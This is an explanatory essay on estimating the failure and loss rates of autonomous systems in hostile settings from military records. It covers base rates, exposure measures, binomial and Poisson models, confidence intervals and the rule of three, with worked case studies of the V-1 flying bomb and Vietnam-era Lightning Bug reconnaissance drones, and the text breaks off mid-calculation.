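# How often autonomous systems fail in hostile settings: what military loss records show

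## How a failure rate is read from a loss record

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task for some time without step-by-step human control. The degree of human control varies widely. A flying bomb of 1944 steered itself from launch to impact, while a modern reconnaissance drone may follow a programmed route as a pilot monitors it over a satellite link. Armed forces have used such machines against opponents for more than eighty years, and some recorded their losses. Those records may help us estimate how often an autonomous system will fail in a hostile setting, meaning a deployment in which an opponent is trying to make it fail.

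The usual way to learn from past cases is to find a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a group of comparable cases, called the reference class. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Simulation-Reality Mismatch* gives an example with crewed aircraft. The US Air Force lost 15 B-52 bombers in 729 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) during eleven days of raids on North Vietnam in December 1972. The magazine puts the loss rate at less than 2%, though the division gives 2.1%, and contrasts it with a figure of 33%. The magazine picked its cases to argue against pessimistic simulations, so they do not show how often forecasts are wrong. Still, anyone planning a second campaign of the same kind would have done better to start from 2% than from 33%. But there is no formula for deciding which past cases are similar enough to count. A loss rate for heavy bombers flying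 at night with jamming support is a poor guide to a slow drone flying alone over the same city.

### Failure, loss, accident and enemy action

A failure is any attempt in which the system does not do its task, or does harm it was not meant to do. A loss is a failure in which the machine is destroyed or never recovered. A single-use weapon that blows itself up on its target has succeeded, so it does not count as a loss.

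Suppose a force flies reconnaissance drones on 100 sorties of 4 hours each over defended territory. Five drones do not return, and 10 others return without usable pictures. The loss rate is 5% per sortie, and the failure rate, which counts both groups, is 15%. Military records tend to give only the loss rate, because a wasted flight is easier to leave out than a missing aircraft.

US military rules also divide losses by cause, separating accidents from enemy action. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) defines a mishap as an event with an unintended outcome that causes death, injury, illness or property damage. It exempts damage by direct enemy action, including damage from manoeuvring under fire or under a perceived threat, but does not exempt suspected friendly fire. The accident statistics therefore include a drone that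 its own side shoots down by mistake, but not one that an enemy missile brings down.

Class A, the most serious mishap category, also omits some losses. An event is Class A if it causes a death, a permanent total disability, the destruction of an aircraft, or damage above a set cost. The 2011 instruction, as amended in 2019, sets that cost at $2 million; the Air Force Safety Center's *Mishap Investigation Process* now gives $2.5 million, so some events that once qualified on cost alone no longer would. The instruction also excludes drones in Groups 1 to 3, the smaller sizes, from the "destroyed aircraft" criterion, so the loss of one is Class A only if it meets one of the other criteria.

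Jamming, which is radio interference meant to cut a machine's control link or satellite navigation, makes it even harder to separate combat losses from accidents. If a drone stops receiving its operator's signals (a lost link) and flies into a hillside, an investigator who knows of a jammer nearby may attribute the crash to enemy action. One who doesn't know will probably record it as an accident. If gunners shot down three of the five drones in the invented record, an engine fault brought down one, and the last vanished after a lost link, the rates depend on how the vanished drone is classified. The combat loss rate is 4% and the accident rate 1% if it is counted as a combat loss, or 3% and 2% if it is counted as an accident. A reader who sees one of these percentages without its definition could easily mistake it for another.

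### Losses per what?

To get a failure rate from a count of losses, you need to know the exposure, which is the amount of use over which the losses were counted. Five losses in ten sorties is a much higher rate than five in ten thousand. Losses divided by exposure give the attrition rate, usually per sortie, but the term is used loosely. The US Air Force definition that the UK Defence Journal quotes describes attrition as a factor, normally a percentage, for losses "within a specified period of time", and doesn't mention sorties or hours. "Five per cent attrition" can therefore mean losses on 5% of flights or the loss of 5% of the fleet in a month.

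The five losses in the invented record give three different rates. The force lost 5 drones in 100 sorties, or 5% per sortie. It lost 5 in 400 flight hours, or 1.25 per 100 hours. If it owned 20 drones, it lost 25% of them. Accident statistics mostly use flight hours. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) defines the mishap rate as mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. On that scale, the invented drone's loss rate is 1,250.

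The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second drone also suffers 5 losses in 100 sorties but stays up for 20 hours each time. The two drones have the same loss rate per sortie, but the second looks five times safer per hour, with 0.25 losses per 100 hours. The better measure depends on where the danger lies. If nearly all of it comes from crossing a defended line on the way in and out, extra hours beyond the line add little risk, and the hourly rate makes the long-endurance drone look safer than it is. If the danger builds up with time, through engine wear or long circling within range of missiles, the hourly rate is fairer. A commander can use the fleet percentage to see how many drones are left, but the percentage lost rises as sorties accumulate, even when flying becomes no more dangerous.

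### Two models and an interval

The observed 5% is the loss rate over 100 past flights. Estimating the underlying risk from it requires a model of how losses arise, and two simple models cover most loss records.

The binomial model suits attempts. It treats each sortie as a trial that ends in loss with probability p, and gives the chance of exactly k losses in n sorties as

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

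The binomial model assumes that the chance of loss, p, is the same on every sortie and that the outcome of one sortie doesn't change the chance of loss on another. With p = 5% and n = 100 sorties, the chance of exactly 5 losses is 18%. The chance of 2 or fewer is 12%, and the chance of 8 or more is 13%. In about a quarter of such campaigns, luck alone would produce a record that looks much better or much worse than the true rate.

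The Poisson model suits events spread over time. It assumes a constant rate of λ losses per hour, with losses in one period independent of those in another. Over T hours the expected number is λT, and

P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!.

For the invented record, λ is 0.0125 per hour and λT is 5. The chance of exactly 5 losses is 17.5%, which is close to the binomial figure because the risk on each sortie is small. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe this model as the nominal case in defence reliability testing. Analysts add up the failures and the hours of all the test articles and assume that one constant failure rate applies to all of them.

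The assumption of a constant failure rate is weak even in peacetime. *Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime* (Kamins, 1968) found that the safety-related reliability of US Air Force jet fighters improves with years of service, as long as maintenance and product improvement continue. Jaussi and Hoffmann raise the same objection to a well-known comparison. In the five years to fiscal 2005, the Predator drone suffered 14.2 losses per 100,000 hours and the crewed A-10 attack aircraft 1.6. But the Predator type began that period with about 17,000 flight hours and the A-10 with about 3.8 million. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the Predator was a newer type, which a single λ for each type cannot show.

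Where the assumptions do hold, a confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the failures observed. The method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, derives in full, works by asking which rates would make the actual record a freak. For 95% confidence it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end:

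- Upper limit: raise p until the chance of 5 or fewer losses in 100 sorties drops to 2.5%. That happens at p = 11.3%.
- Lower limit: reduce p until the chance of 5 or more losses drops to 2.5%. That happens at p = 1.6%.

A spreadsheet can calculate both limits directly. The lower is the 2.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 96, and the upper is the 97.5% point of one with parameters 6 and 95. Even after a hundred sorties, the upper limit on the true loss rate is about seven times the lower. The Poisson method gives nearly the same result. For a count of 5, McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists limits of 1.62 and 11.67 expected events. Dividing these by 400 hours gives 0.41 and 2.92 losses per 100 hours.

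For 5 losses in 100 sorties, the textbook shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval of 0.7% to 9.3%. Both limits are too low, and with a single loss in 100 sorties the lower limit would be negative, which is impossible for a loss rate. *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, NIST, criticizes the shortcut for allowing negative limits and recommends the Wilson interval, which gives 2.2% to 11.2% here. The page also describes the exact method, for use with very small samples or very few failures. In its example, with 4 defective items in a sample of 20, even a 90% interval runs from 7% to 40%.

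Exact intervals cover the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more, so they are somewhat wider than they need to be. Scholz accepts the extra width as a precaution when the events are accidents. For war records, the choice between exact and Wilson intervals hardly matters, because uncertainty about what was counted is usually larger than the difference between them.

### When nothing has failed yet

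A new system often arrives with a perfect record, and a perfect record has its own arithmetic. If the true loss rate is p, the chance of n sorties without a loss is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean run satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, this upper 95% bound on the failure rate after n attempts without a failure is about 3/n for large n, a result known as the rule of three. If all 100 of the invented sorties had returned, the rule would give a bound of 3%, and the exact calculation gives 2.95%. The rule puts the whole 5% error on one side. McMaster University's table splits the error between two sides, so it has 3.69 in place of 3 for a count of zero. It is not always clear which convention a published bound follows.

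Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule of three to keyhole operations in which surgeons had reported no major blood vessel injuries. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Showing that a loss rate is below 1% takes 300 sorties without a loss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000. According to the UK Defence Journal, British planners assume an average of one loss per 30,000 flight hours when sizing their fleet of crewed F-35 fighters. Demonstrating a rate that low from a loss-free record alone would take about 90,000 flight hours.

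In June 1982 Israeli fighters flew 1,100 sorties against Syrian air defences in Lebanon without a loss, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Analysts' models of similar defences had predicted losses of 10% to 20%. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the loss rate of about 0.27% per sortie, which applies only to that air force against those defences in that month.

People often use an upper bound as a best estimate, but the best estimate can be much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new dye for X-ray imaging that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at 1.8%. But the old dye caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and few doctors would expect the new one to be twelve times worse. The paper starts from the old dye's rate,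 with allowance for uncertainty, and uses Bayes' rule to update on the 167 patients. The estimated risk is then 0.022%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.11%.

Their remedy again depends on a reference class, since it uses the old dye as the comparable past case. That choice is easier to defend in medicine than in war, where an opponent may have spent the intervening years preparing for the new machine. But leaving out prior knowledge does not make the answer neutral. Winkler and colleagues show that several commonly used starting points, all supposedly uninformative, give widely different answers when no failures have been recorded. Scholz mentions a rougher compromise, which is to pretend that the next attempt will fail and estimate the failure rate as 1/(n + 1). After 100 sorties without a failure, this gives about 1%, a third of the rule-of-three bound, but as an upper bound it has only 63%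 confidence.

Using a cautious estimate in a later calculation can also lead to a reckless conclusion. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that the child was really ill came out at 1.8% when they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-alarm rate, and 5.3% when they used their best estimate of that rate. A similar problem arises when an investigator tries to work out whether an enemy brought down a missing drone. Using a worst-case accident rate makes an accident look likelier than it was, and the enemy less capable.

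### Survival over repeated missions

Even a low loss rate per mission compounds over many missions. If a drone has probability p of being lost on each mission, it survives n missions with probability (1 − p)^n, and the average number of missions it flies, including the one on which it is lost, is 1/p. At a 5% loss rate, that average is 20, but a drone is more likely than not to be lost by its fourteenth mission. The average is higher because a minority of drones survive much longer.

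The uncertainty also compounds. The table shows the formula's results for the estimate from the invented record and for both ends of its 95% interval.

| | Loss rate 1.6% | Loss rate 5% | Loss rate 11.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 10 missions | 85% | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of surviving 20 missions | 72% | 36% | 9% |
| Chance of surviving 50 missions | 44% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Average missions to loss | 61 | 20 | 9 |

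If the true loss rate is 5% per mission, a commander who plans 20 missions for each of 20 such drones should expect about 7 to survive. The same record is consistent with loss rates that would leave between 2 and 14, before allowing for chance in the new campaign.

### How war breaks the assumptions

These calculations are valid only if the risk is steady, the attempts are independent and the count is complete. The risk may not stay steady, because defenders can learn from each sortie. Suppose the first 50 invented sorties all returned and the 5 losses came in the last 50. If the risk were constant, all five losses would fall in the second half by chance only about 3% of the time, so a change in the defence is a serious possibility. The loss rate in the second half is 10%, with an exact interval of 3% to 22%, and is more relevant to the 101st sortie than the overall average of 5%. Attackers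 also adapt, so the rate may fall again, as in the contest over long-range attack drones between Russia and Ukraine.

Attempts are also not independent. Machines fly in groups, share software and navigation signals, and meet the same air-defence battery on the same night. If the 100 sorties were 20 raids of five drones, and one raid lost all five, the record shows one lost raid in 20. The estimate is still 5%, but the exact interval now runs from 0.1% to 25%. The Israeli record of zero losses is weaker evidence for the same reason, since the sorties belonged to one campaign against the air defences, and each battery destroyed made later flights safer. Even so, a loss rate near 10% would be compatible with that result only if the 1,100 sorties were equivalent to about 30 independent trials or fewer. The forecast was wrong for that campaign by any reasonable reckoning, although the upper bound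 of 0.27% is probably too low.

Finally, records are incomplete, and the gaps are seldom random. Some are due to secrecy. According to the Air Force Safety Center, safety privilege prevents the release of its mishap investigation reports outside the Pentagon's safety community, though a separate accident board may publish its own findings. Claims of enemy aircraft shot down come from people with an interest in a high number. A force that loses cheap machines by the thousand may not log each launch, which is why even the number of launches is disputed for small attack drones at the front in Ukraine. If 20 of the invented sorties had gone unrecorded, all of them safe, the loss rate would appear as 6.3% instead of 5%. If two losses had gone unrecorded, it would appear as 3%. A confidence interval doesn't account for either error, and an estimate for a new system that pools several such records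 will also contain these errors.

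## The V-1 flying bomb, 1944–45

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft carrying about 850 kg of explosive. Germany launched more than 10,000 of them at Britain between June 1944 and March 1945, nearly all at London. *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)* (Evans and Delaney, 2018) describes the V-1 as autonomous. It is the closest historical case to a fully autonomous machine used in large numbers against an opponent. Each V-1 flew only once, like the one-way attack drones Russia and Ukraine now use against each other.

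*The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* (Werrell, 1985) describes the V-1's simple guidance system. A gyroscopic autopilot held the course set by a magnetic compass, and a barometric device controlled the altitude. A small propeller turned as the bomb flew, and after a preset number of turns it fired two detonators. These locked the rudder and elevators and opened spoilers on the tail, which tipped the bomb into a dive.

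The launch crew set the bomb's course and distance beforehand, and nobody could steer it or call it back after launch. British committees looked for a way to interfere with it by radio, but Hill (1948), who commanded the air defences, reports in *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* that it had no radio control. The bomb could not dodge. It flew a straight course at 600 to 900 metres, reaching about 550 km/h at the English coast.

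The V-1 is a useful benchmark because no one could control it after launch. The rescue share is the fraction of faults or successful attacks that a person or backup corrects before they become recorded failures. For a V-1 in flight, this share was zero, so the record shows how often the machine failed without such correction.

### From ramp to London

The fullest count is in Collier's *The Flying-Bomb Offensive* (1957), an appendix to the British official history that draws on German and British sources. Each percentage in the table is a share of the number in the row above it, except in the last row.

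| | 12 June–15 July 1944 | 16 July–5 Sept 1944 | 16 Sept 1944–14 Jan 1945 (from aircraft) | 3–29 March 1945 | Whole campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 4,361 | 4,656 | 1,200 | 275 | 10,492 |
| Observed by the defences | 2,934 (67%) | 3,791 (81%) | 638 (53%) | 125 (45%) | 7,488 (71%) |
| Got past the defences | 1,693 (58%) | 1,569 (41%) | 235 (37%) | 34 (27%) | 3,531 (47%) |
| Reached London | 1,270 (75%) | 1,070 (68%) | 66 (28%) | 13 (38%) | 2,419 (69%) |
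| Reached London, share of launches | 29% | 23% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 23% |

The chance of success is the product of the three stages. For the whole campaign it is

0.714 × 0.472 × 0.685 = 0.231,

so about 77% of launches failed. With so many launches, the 95% interval around the success rate is very narrow, from 22.3% to 23.9%. Yet the rates for three of the four periods fall outside it. The interval assumes one constant chance of success, and the V-1 never had one.

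The table does not show how many bombs crossed the coast. By Hill's account, just under 3,000 bombs came within range of the defences in the first five weeks, and about 2,500 crossed the coast. For the whole campaign, Collier's chapter *The Flying Bomb* (1957) gives only a rough estimate that half of the bombs aimed at London came down on British soil.

"London" here means the wartime civil defence region, which covered 1,869 square kilometres, about the area of a circle 24 km in radius. Evans and Delaney count 966 hits on the County of London, the densely populated core. If the task was to hit that core, the success rate was only 9%.

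The main totals agree well. Evans and Delaney, using National Archives files, count 10,386 launches and 2,420 hits on the region, which also gives a success rate of 23%. The figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *V-1 Launches, June 1944-March 1945* (2020) add up to 10,495 launches. About 210 bombs were aimed at other cities, and leaving them out raises the success rate only to 23.5%.

The sources disagree more about how many bombs were lost at each stage. Hill thought that four in every five bombs launched (80%) came within range of the defences, but Collier's figures for the same weeks give 67%. The number of bombs claimed destroyed also fell after officials compared the claims with civil defence reports. A September 1944 newsreel in the Imperial War Museums' collection credits fighters, guns and balloons with about 3,680 bombs, while the checked total up to 5 September was 3,463.

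Some figures differ only because they use different denominators. Werrell gives the share of bombs shot down in March 1945 as 72.8% in one place and 33.1% in another. Both are correct, since the 91 bombs shot down were 72.8% of the 125 observed and 33.1% of the 275 launched.

### Faults and enemy action

Of the 10,492 bombs, the defences destroyed 3,957 (38%). They never observed another 3,004 (29%), and 1,112 (11%) got past them but missed London. Most of the failures in these last two groups were probably caused by the bombs themselves. Werrell says that about 2,000 bombs crashed shortly after take-off, which leaves about 1,000 of the unobserved ones unexplained. Some presumably strayed or fell into the sea. Others may never have existed, because Collier estimated most of the figures for launches from aircraft.

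Of the first ten bombs, launched on 13 June, five crashed almost at once and another disappeared. When the attack resumed on 15–16 June, 45 of the 244 bombs aimed at London (18%) crashed soon after leaving the ramps. Even these losses are hard to attribute to the machine alone, because Allied bombing had disrupted the railways that supplied the launch sites, and on the first night two-thirds of the sites had not yet fired a trial shot.

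German tests between August and November 1944 help separate the bomb's own failures from losses to enemy fire, because nobody was shooting at it. Only 31.4% of 258 bombs landed within the permitted distance of the aiming point (30 km for a 225 km flight, 15 km for a 100 km flight). The Germans blamed premature crashes for at least 35% of the failures, or about 24% of test flights. That is not far below the 29% of bombs that British defences never detected, which suggests that most of the undetected bombs had broken down.

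Leaving out the middle stage gives a rough estimate that 49% of V-1s would have reached London without any defences over Britain (0.714 × 0.685). This assumes that the bombs that were destroyed would otherwise have flown as accurately as those that got through. The defences let 47% of the observed bombs past, so on this estimate faults and poor aim reduced the share reaching London by about as much as all the fighters, guns and balloons together. The test results suggest that 49% may be too high.

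The raid on Manchester on 24 December 1944 came close to a test of the V-1's accuracy without interception. About 50 German aircraft launched the bombs from a point off the coast beyond most of the guns. Thirty bombs crossed the coast and the defences destroyed none of them, yet only one reached the city. Eleven, or about a fifth of those launched, fell within 24 km of the city's centre, an area about the size of the London region. Launching from the air was, however, less accurate than launching from a ramp.

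Interception did not always prevent harm, either, so a bomb listed as destroyed had not necessarily failed. On the first full day of attacks, the defences brought down 33 bombs, and 11 of those fell in built-up parts of London.

### Moving the guns to the coast

At first, most of the anti-aircraft guns were on the North Downs, the hills south of London, and fighters operated around them. The guns and fighters got in each other's way. The bombs also flew too high for the light guns and too low and fast for the heavy ones, whose crews had little time to aim. In the first five weeks, the guns destroyed 9% of the bombs observed, while fighters destroyed 32%.

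On 13 July 1944 Hill decided to move the whole gun belt to the coast, and the heavy guns were ready there four days later. Their radar now had a clear view over the sea, without echoes from the hills. The gunners could also use proximity fuses, which burst a shell near its target. Inland, these shells were a danger to people on the ground. Werrell reports that proximity-fused shells were about five times as effective as those with time or contact fuses.

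| Share of observed bombs destroyed | 12 June–15 July | 16 July–5 Sept |
|---|---|---|
| By guns | 9% | 32% |
| By fighters | 32% | 22% |
| By balloons | 2% | 5% |
| All defences | 42.3% | 58.6% |

The averages do not show how quickly the defences improved. They destroyed about half of the observed bombs in the first week after the move, 74% in the third week of August and 83% in the last days of the attack from France. On 28 August the defences brought down 90 of 97 bombs, and only four reached London.

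Collier calls the new deployment the largest single contribution to this success, but the figures can't show how much of the gain it caused. In the same weeks the gunners received American radar sets, better aiming computers, more guns and quicker mountings, and they had more practice. The choice of baseline also matters. In the week of 6–13 July, with good weather and fewer bombs, the old arrangement had destroyed 57%. Comparing that week with the first one on the coast would have suggested that the move had failed.

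The Germans fitted some V-1s with wing attachments for cutting balloon cables and launched some from aircraft to attack from new directions, but a V-1 in flight kept to the same straight course whatever defences it met. A loss rate measured in June would have been badly out of date by August, even though the weapon had barely changed.

### Clarke's test of where the bombs fell

Many Londoners believed that the bombs fell in clusters. R. D. Clarke, an actuary at the Prudential insurance company, checked this with the Poisson model, using areas in place of hours. Clarke (1946), in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*, took 144 square kilometres of south London and divided them into 576 squares of a quarter of a square kilometre each. The area had received 537 bombs, an average of 537/576 = 0.932 per square. If every square was equally likely to be hit, and no hit affected another, the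 expected number of squares with k hits is

576 × e^(−0.932) × 0.932^k / k!.

| Hits in a square | Actual squares | Expected squares | Squared difference ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 229 | 226.74 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 211 | 211.39 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 93 | 98.54 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 35 | 30.62 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 7 | 7.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 or more | 1 | 1.57 | 0.21 |

Clustering would have produced more empty squares and more squares with several hits than chance would. Clarke measured the mismatch with the chi-squared statistic, the sum of the last column, which is 1.17. The test has four degrees of freedom because the table has six rows, and one degree is lost because the total is fixed and another because the average came from the data. Chance alone would give a mismatch at least this large 88% of the time, so the counts don't support clustering. Random scatter would produce about 39 squares with three or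 more hits, close to the 43 observed, though someone living in one of those squares might well have suspected deliberate aim.

Clarke suggested that the example might suit future textbooks, and Feller used it in one, calling the fit "surprisingly good". However, Clarke had chosen an area where the average density of hits was nearly constant. Across the whole region, Evans and Delaney found that hits thinned out with distance from Tower Bridge. *Double cross*, a study of the V-2 rocket, applied Clarke's method to a larger area in and around London and got a chi-squared of 286, too large to attribute to chance. Variation in average density can produce such a result even if every rocket lands independently.

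The test also covers only bombs that arrived. If faults and gunfire remove bombs at random on the way, the rest still follow a Poisson pattern, whether 90% or 10% of the bombs get through. Clarke's close fit therefore provides no evidence about the V-1's failure rate. It also does not show that the failures were independent of one another, and the first night's crashes suggest they were not.

### One weapon, one very large target

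The V-1 had one simple task, and most of the record comes from one campaign against one enormous city. Antwerp provides a partial check. According to Werrell, the Germans aimed about 4,900 V-1s at it, and the Allies defended its docks with guns and balloons but no fighters. The Allies destroyed 64% of the 2,759 bombs that threatened the docks, about the same share as over Britain after the guns had moved. But only 211 bombs hit the port area, about 4% of those launched, compared with 23% for London. Most of that difference arose after the bombs had passed the defences. Only 21% of those that got through hit the port, compared with 69% for London, because the port was a much smaller target.

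The Antwerp rate is less certain, because launches against the Continent are poorly documented. Werrell puts the total for all Continental targets at 7,400 to 9,000, while Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 11,988 for Belgium alone.

British deception also complicates the London record. Britain controlled the German agents in the country and used them to send false reports of where the bombs were landing. *Double cross* quotes the account of R. V. Jones, an intelligence scientist who had noticed that the bombs tended to fall short. He proposed pairing the locations of bombs that had flown long with the times of bombs that had fallen short, so that any German correction would shorten the range further. A few V-1s carried radio transmitters that revealed the true pattern, but the Germans trusted the agents instead.

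It is less clear whether the false reports changed where the bombs fell. For the main attack from France, the average point of impact was 5.6 km south of Tower Bridge, the probable aiming point. Evans and Delaney consider that an ordinary error for this guidance system, and note that German officers later said they had never changed their aim. But the aim would also have stayed the same if the false reports discouraged a correction that the Germans would otherwise have made. The dispute matters little for the 23% success rate, because 5.6 km is a small error against a region 24 km in radius. At Antwerp, the defended circle around the docks had a radius of 6.4 km, so the same error would have put the average point of impact almost at its edge.

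## Reconnaissance drones over North Vietnam, 1964–75

The Lightning Bug was a jet-powered reconnaissance drone that the Ryan company adapted from one of its target drones. Unlike the V-1, which flew only once, it was designed to return, and a few flew dozens of missions. Strategic Air Command, which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers, first sent Lightning Bugs over China in August 1964. It moved them to South Vietnam that October and flew them until Saigon fell in April 1975. The loss rate changed so much over those years that the average for the whole war is a poor guide to any one period.

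### Launch, flight and recovery

A DC-130 transport carried the drones under its wings, usually two at a time, and released them in flight. According to Project CHECO's *Buffalo Hunter* (1973), an Air Force report on the operation in 1970–72, operators programmed a track before the mission. A compass, a Doppler radar that measured movement over the ground, and an autopilot then guided the drone along the track, over its targets and on to a recovery area. The pictures were stored on film in the drone, so they were usually lost if it did not return.

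According to Whitmore (2017), in *Lightning in a Bottle*, a typical flight lasted 55 minutes and covered 430 nautical miles (about 800 km). The drone then opened a parachute. At first, the drones drifted all the way to the ground, so the wind could carry them into jungle or the sea, and a hard landing could ruin the film. From 1966, a helicopter with hooks on long poles caught the parachute in mid-air and winched the drone in.

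The early drones followed their programme without human help. From 1966 an officer on the launch aircraft could correct the course by microwave link while the drone was in line of sight, and from June 1972 some drones also sent back television pictures for steering. The Lightning Bug therefore had more human help than the V-1, especially late in the war. The loss totals don't show how many flights these corrections saved.

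### From two-thirds to a few per cent

*Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010) reports that the first seven drone missions, over China, produced only two reels of film. In July 1965 North Vietnam's new SA-2s, Soviet radar-guided missiles that could reach very high altitudes, began shooting down US aircraft. Late that year the defences shot down 16 of 24 high-altitude drones. From 1970 to 1972 they destroyed only 2–3%, and in 1972 flight reliability reached about 90%.

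The exact method gives a 95% interval of 45% to 84% for 16 losses out of 24. Even the lower limit is about fifteen times the later rate. But Ehrhard's 24 may refer to drones rather than flights. If each drone made two flights on average, the loss rate per flight was 33%, which is still very high.

The loss rates below are based on a table of flights by model that Whitmore reproduces. The table comes from a book co-written by William Wagner, who worked for Ryan. Ehrhard also relies on Wagner for many figures, so agreement between the two histories is not independent confirmation.

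| Model and task | In use | Flights | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, high-altitude photography | Aug 1964–Dec 1965 | 78 | 38.5% |
| G, high-altitude photography | Oct 1965–Aug 1967 | 83 | 45.8% |
| J, low-altitude photography | Mar 1966–Nov 1967 | 94 | 35.1% |
| H, high-altitude photography | Mar 1967–Jul 1971 | 138 | 36.2% |
| SA, low-altitude photography | Dec 1967–May 1968 | 90 | 36.7% |
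| SB, low-altitude photography | Mar 1968–Jan 1969 | 159 | 23.9% |
| SC, low-altitude photography | Jan 1969–Jun 1973 | 1,651 | 12.8% |
| TE, interception of radio signals | Feb 1970–Jun 1973 | 268 | 8.6% |
| TF, interception of radio signals | Feb 1973–Jun 1975 | 216 | 3.2% |
| SD, low-altitude photography | Jun 1974–Apr 1975 | 183 | 2.7% |

Whitmore counts 3,435 flights and 2,873 recoveries for the whole programme, which leaves 562 losses, or 16.4%. Another widely quoted total is 578 losses, or 16.8%. The 95% interval around the second figure is narrow, from 15.6% to 18.1%, because there were so many flights, but none of the models in the table had a loss rate in this range. The overall rate must have passed through 17% around 1969, as the SC replaced the SB, but it didn't stay there.

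The pooled loss rate is an average weighted by the number of flights, and the SC alone made 48% of the flights. For the models that had left service by the end of January 1969, the pooled rate is 34%. The rate for all models is only 17% because the Air Force flew far more often after losses had dropped. If the war had lasted another five years at the 1974–75 loss rate, the average would have fallen further, even though the losses over Hanoi in 1965 would have been the same.

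The total also includes 484 flights by the TE and TF models, which flew mostly off Korea, in international airspace, to pick up radar and radio signals. Without these flights, the loss rate rises to 18%.

Even the SC's loss rate of 12.8%, at 55 minutes a flight, equals about 14,000 losses per 100,000 flight hours. That is hundreds of times the accident rate of the early Predator drone.

### One drone, 68 flights

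The longest-serving Lightning Bug, an SC that its crews called Tom Cat, flew 68 missions before it was lost in September 1974. Its career gives another way to test the possible loss rates, because a drone with a constant loss rate p per mission reaches its 68th mission with probability (1 − p)^67.

It would be unfair to apply that formula to Tom Cat alone, because the drone is famous only for having lasted longest. The better question is how likely it is that any drone in the fleet would last so long. Ehrhard puts the number of low-altitude S-series drones, the family that includes the SC, at more than 420. If 420 drones each flew until lost, the chance that at least one reached its 68th flight is

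1 − [1 − (1 − p)^67]^420.

| Loss rate per flight | Chance for one drone | Chance for at least one of 420 |
|---|---|---|
| 66.7% (late 1965) | 1 in 10^32 | practically zero |
| 16.8% (whole programme) | 1 in 230,000 | 0.2% |
| 12.8% (SC average) | 1 in 9,700 | 4% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,200 | 30% |
| 5% | 1 in 31 | almost certain |

Tom Cat's record is therefore hard to reconcile with a constant loss rate much above 13%, and it is unlikely even at the SC's average rate. The most likely explanation is that the risk fell during Tom Cat's career, or that the drone flew easier missions than most. The test sets no lower limit on the loss rate, because many drones were still intact when the flights ended and could have broken the record if they had kept flying.

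Whitmore also reports that planners expected a drone to last 2.5 sorties, which implies a loss rate of 40% (1/2.5), and that the drones averaged 7.3. That average must rest on a different count, because 3,435 flights work out to 6.1 per loss (562 losses) and 3.4 per drone flown (1,016 drones). The 3.4 figure is low partly because it includes about 450 drones that were never lost.

### Why fewer drones were lost

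The most visible change was altitude. High-altitude drones could not photograph through monsoon cloud, so in 1966 the Air Force introduced a model that flew below it. Whitmore gives the SA-2's minimum effective altitude as 3,000 feet (about 900 metres), and the later S-series drones usually flew below that, at 500 to 1,500 feet. Low flight alone can't explain the improvement, because the first two low-altitude models in the table lost 35% and 37% of their flights, about the same as the high-altitude H.

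In 1966 the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency that funded the programme, asked for ten cheap decoy drones with devices that enlarged their radar image. A decoy flew close to a camera drone and turned away near the target to lure the missile crews away. Ehrhard reports that this worked only briefly, until the radar operators learned to tell the two apart.

Electronic support lasted longer, and in 1969 Air Force and Marine Corps aircraft flew about 75 electronic warfare sorties a month for the drones, although Strategic Air Command received less than half the Air Force jamming support it requested. The SA-2's radar needed about 30 seconds to lock on, so route planners programmed a turn every 30 seconds. They also sent drones over populated areas, where missile crews were reluctant to fire because spent rocket motors and fragments would fall on people below.

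Finally, the operation became routine. Most flights now used one model, the SC, which simplified maintenance and the supply of parts. Military crews with years of experience had largely taken over from contractors. These changes overlapped, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributed, just as we can't isolate the effect of moving the guns in the V-1 record. But losses fell from 37% to 24% to 13% across three successive models of the same low-altitude family, and altitude was not the main difference between them.

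### Enemy fire, faults and recovery

A drone could be lost to enemy fire, to a fault or navigation error, or in the final minutes as the helicopter tried to catch it. A drone lost at one stage never faced the risks of later ones, so a crash on the way in ruled out being shot down over the target, and a missile hit ruled out a parachute failure. As with the V-1, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of surviving each stage.

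For the SC, a rough breakdown is possible. If enemy fire took 2.5% of flights, the middle of Ehrhard's range for 1970–72, and recovery succeeded 98.1% of the time, as it did in 1972–74, those two stages alone would have returned 0.975 × 0.981 = 95.6% of drones. In fact 87.2% came back. The remaining stage must therefore have had a success rate of

0.872 / 0.956 = 91%,

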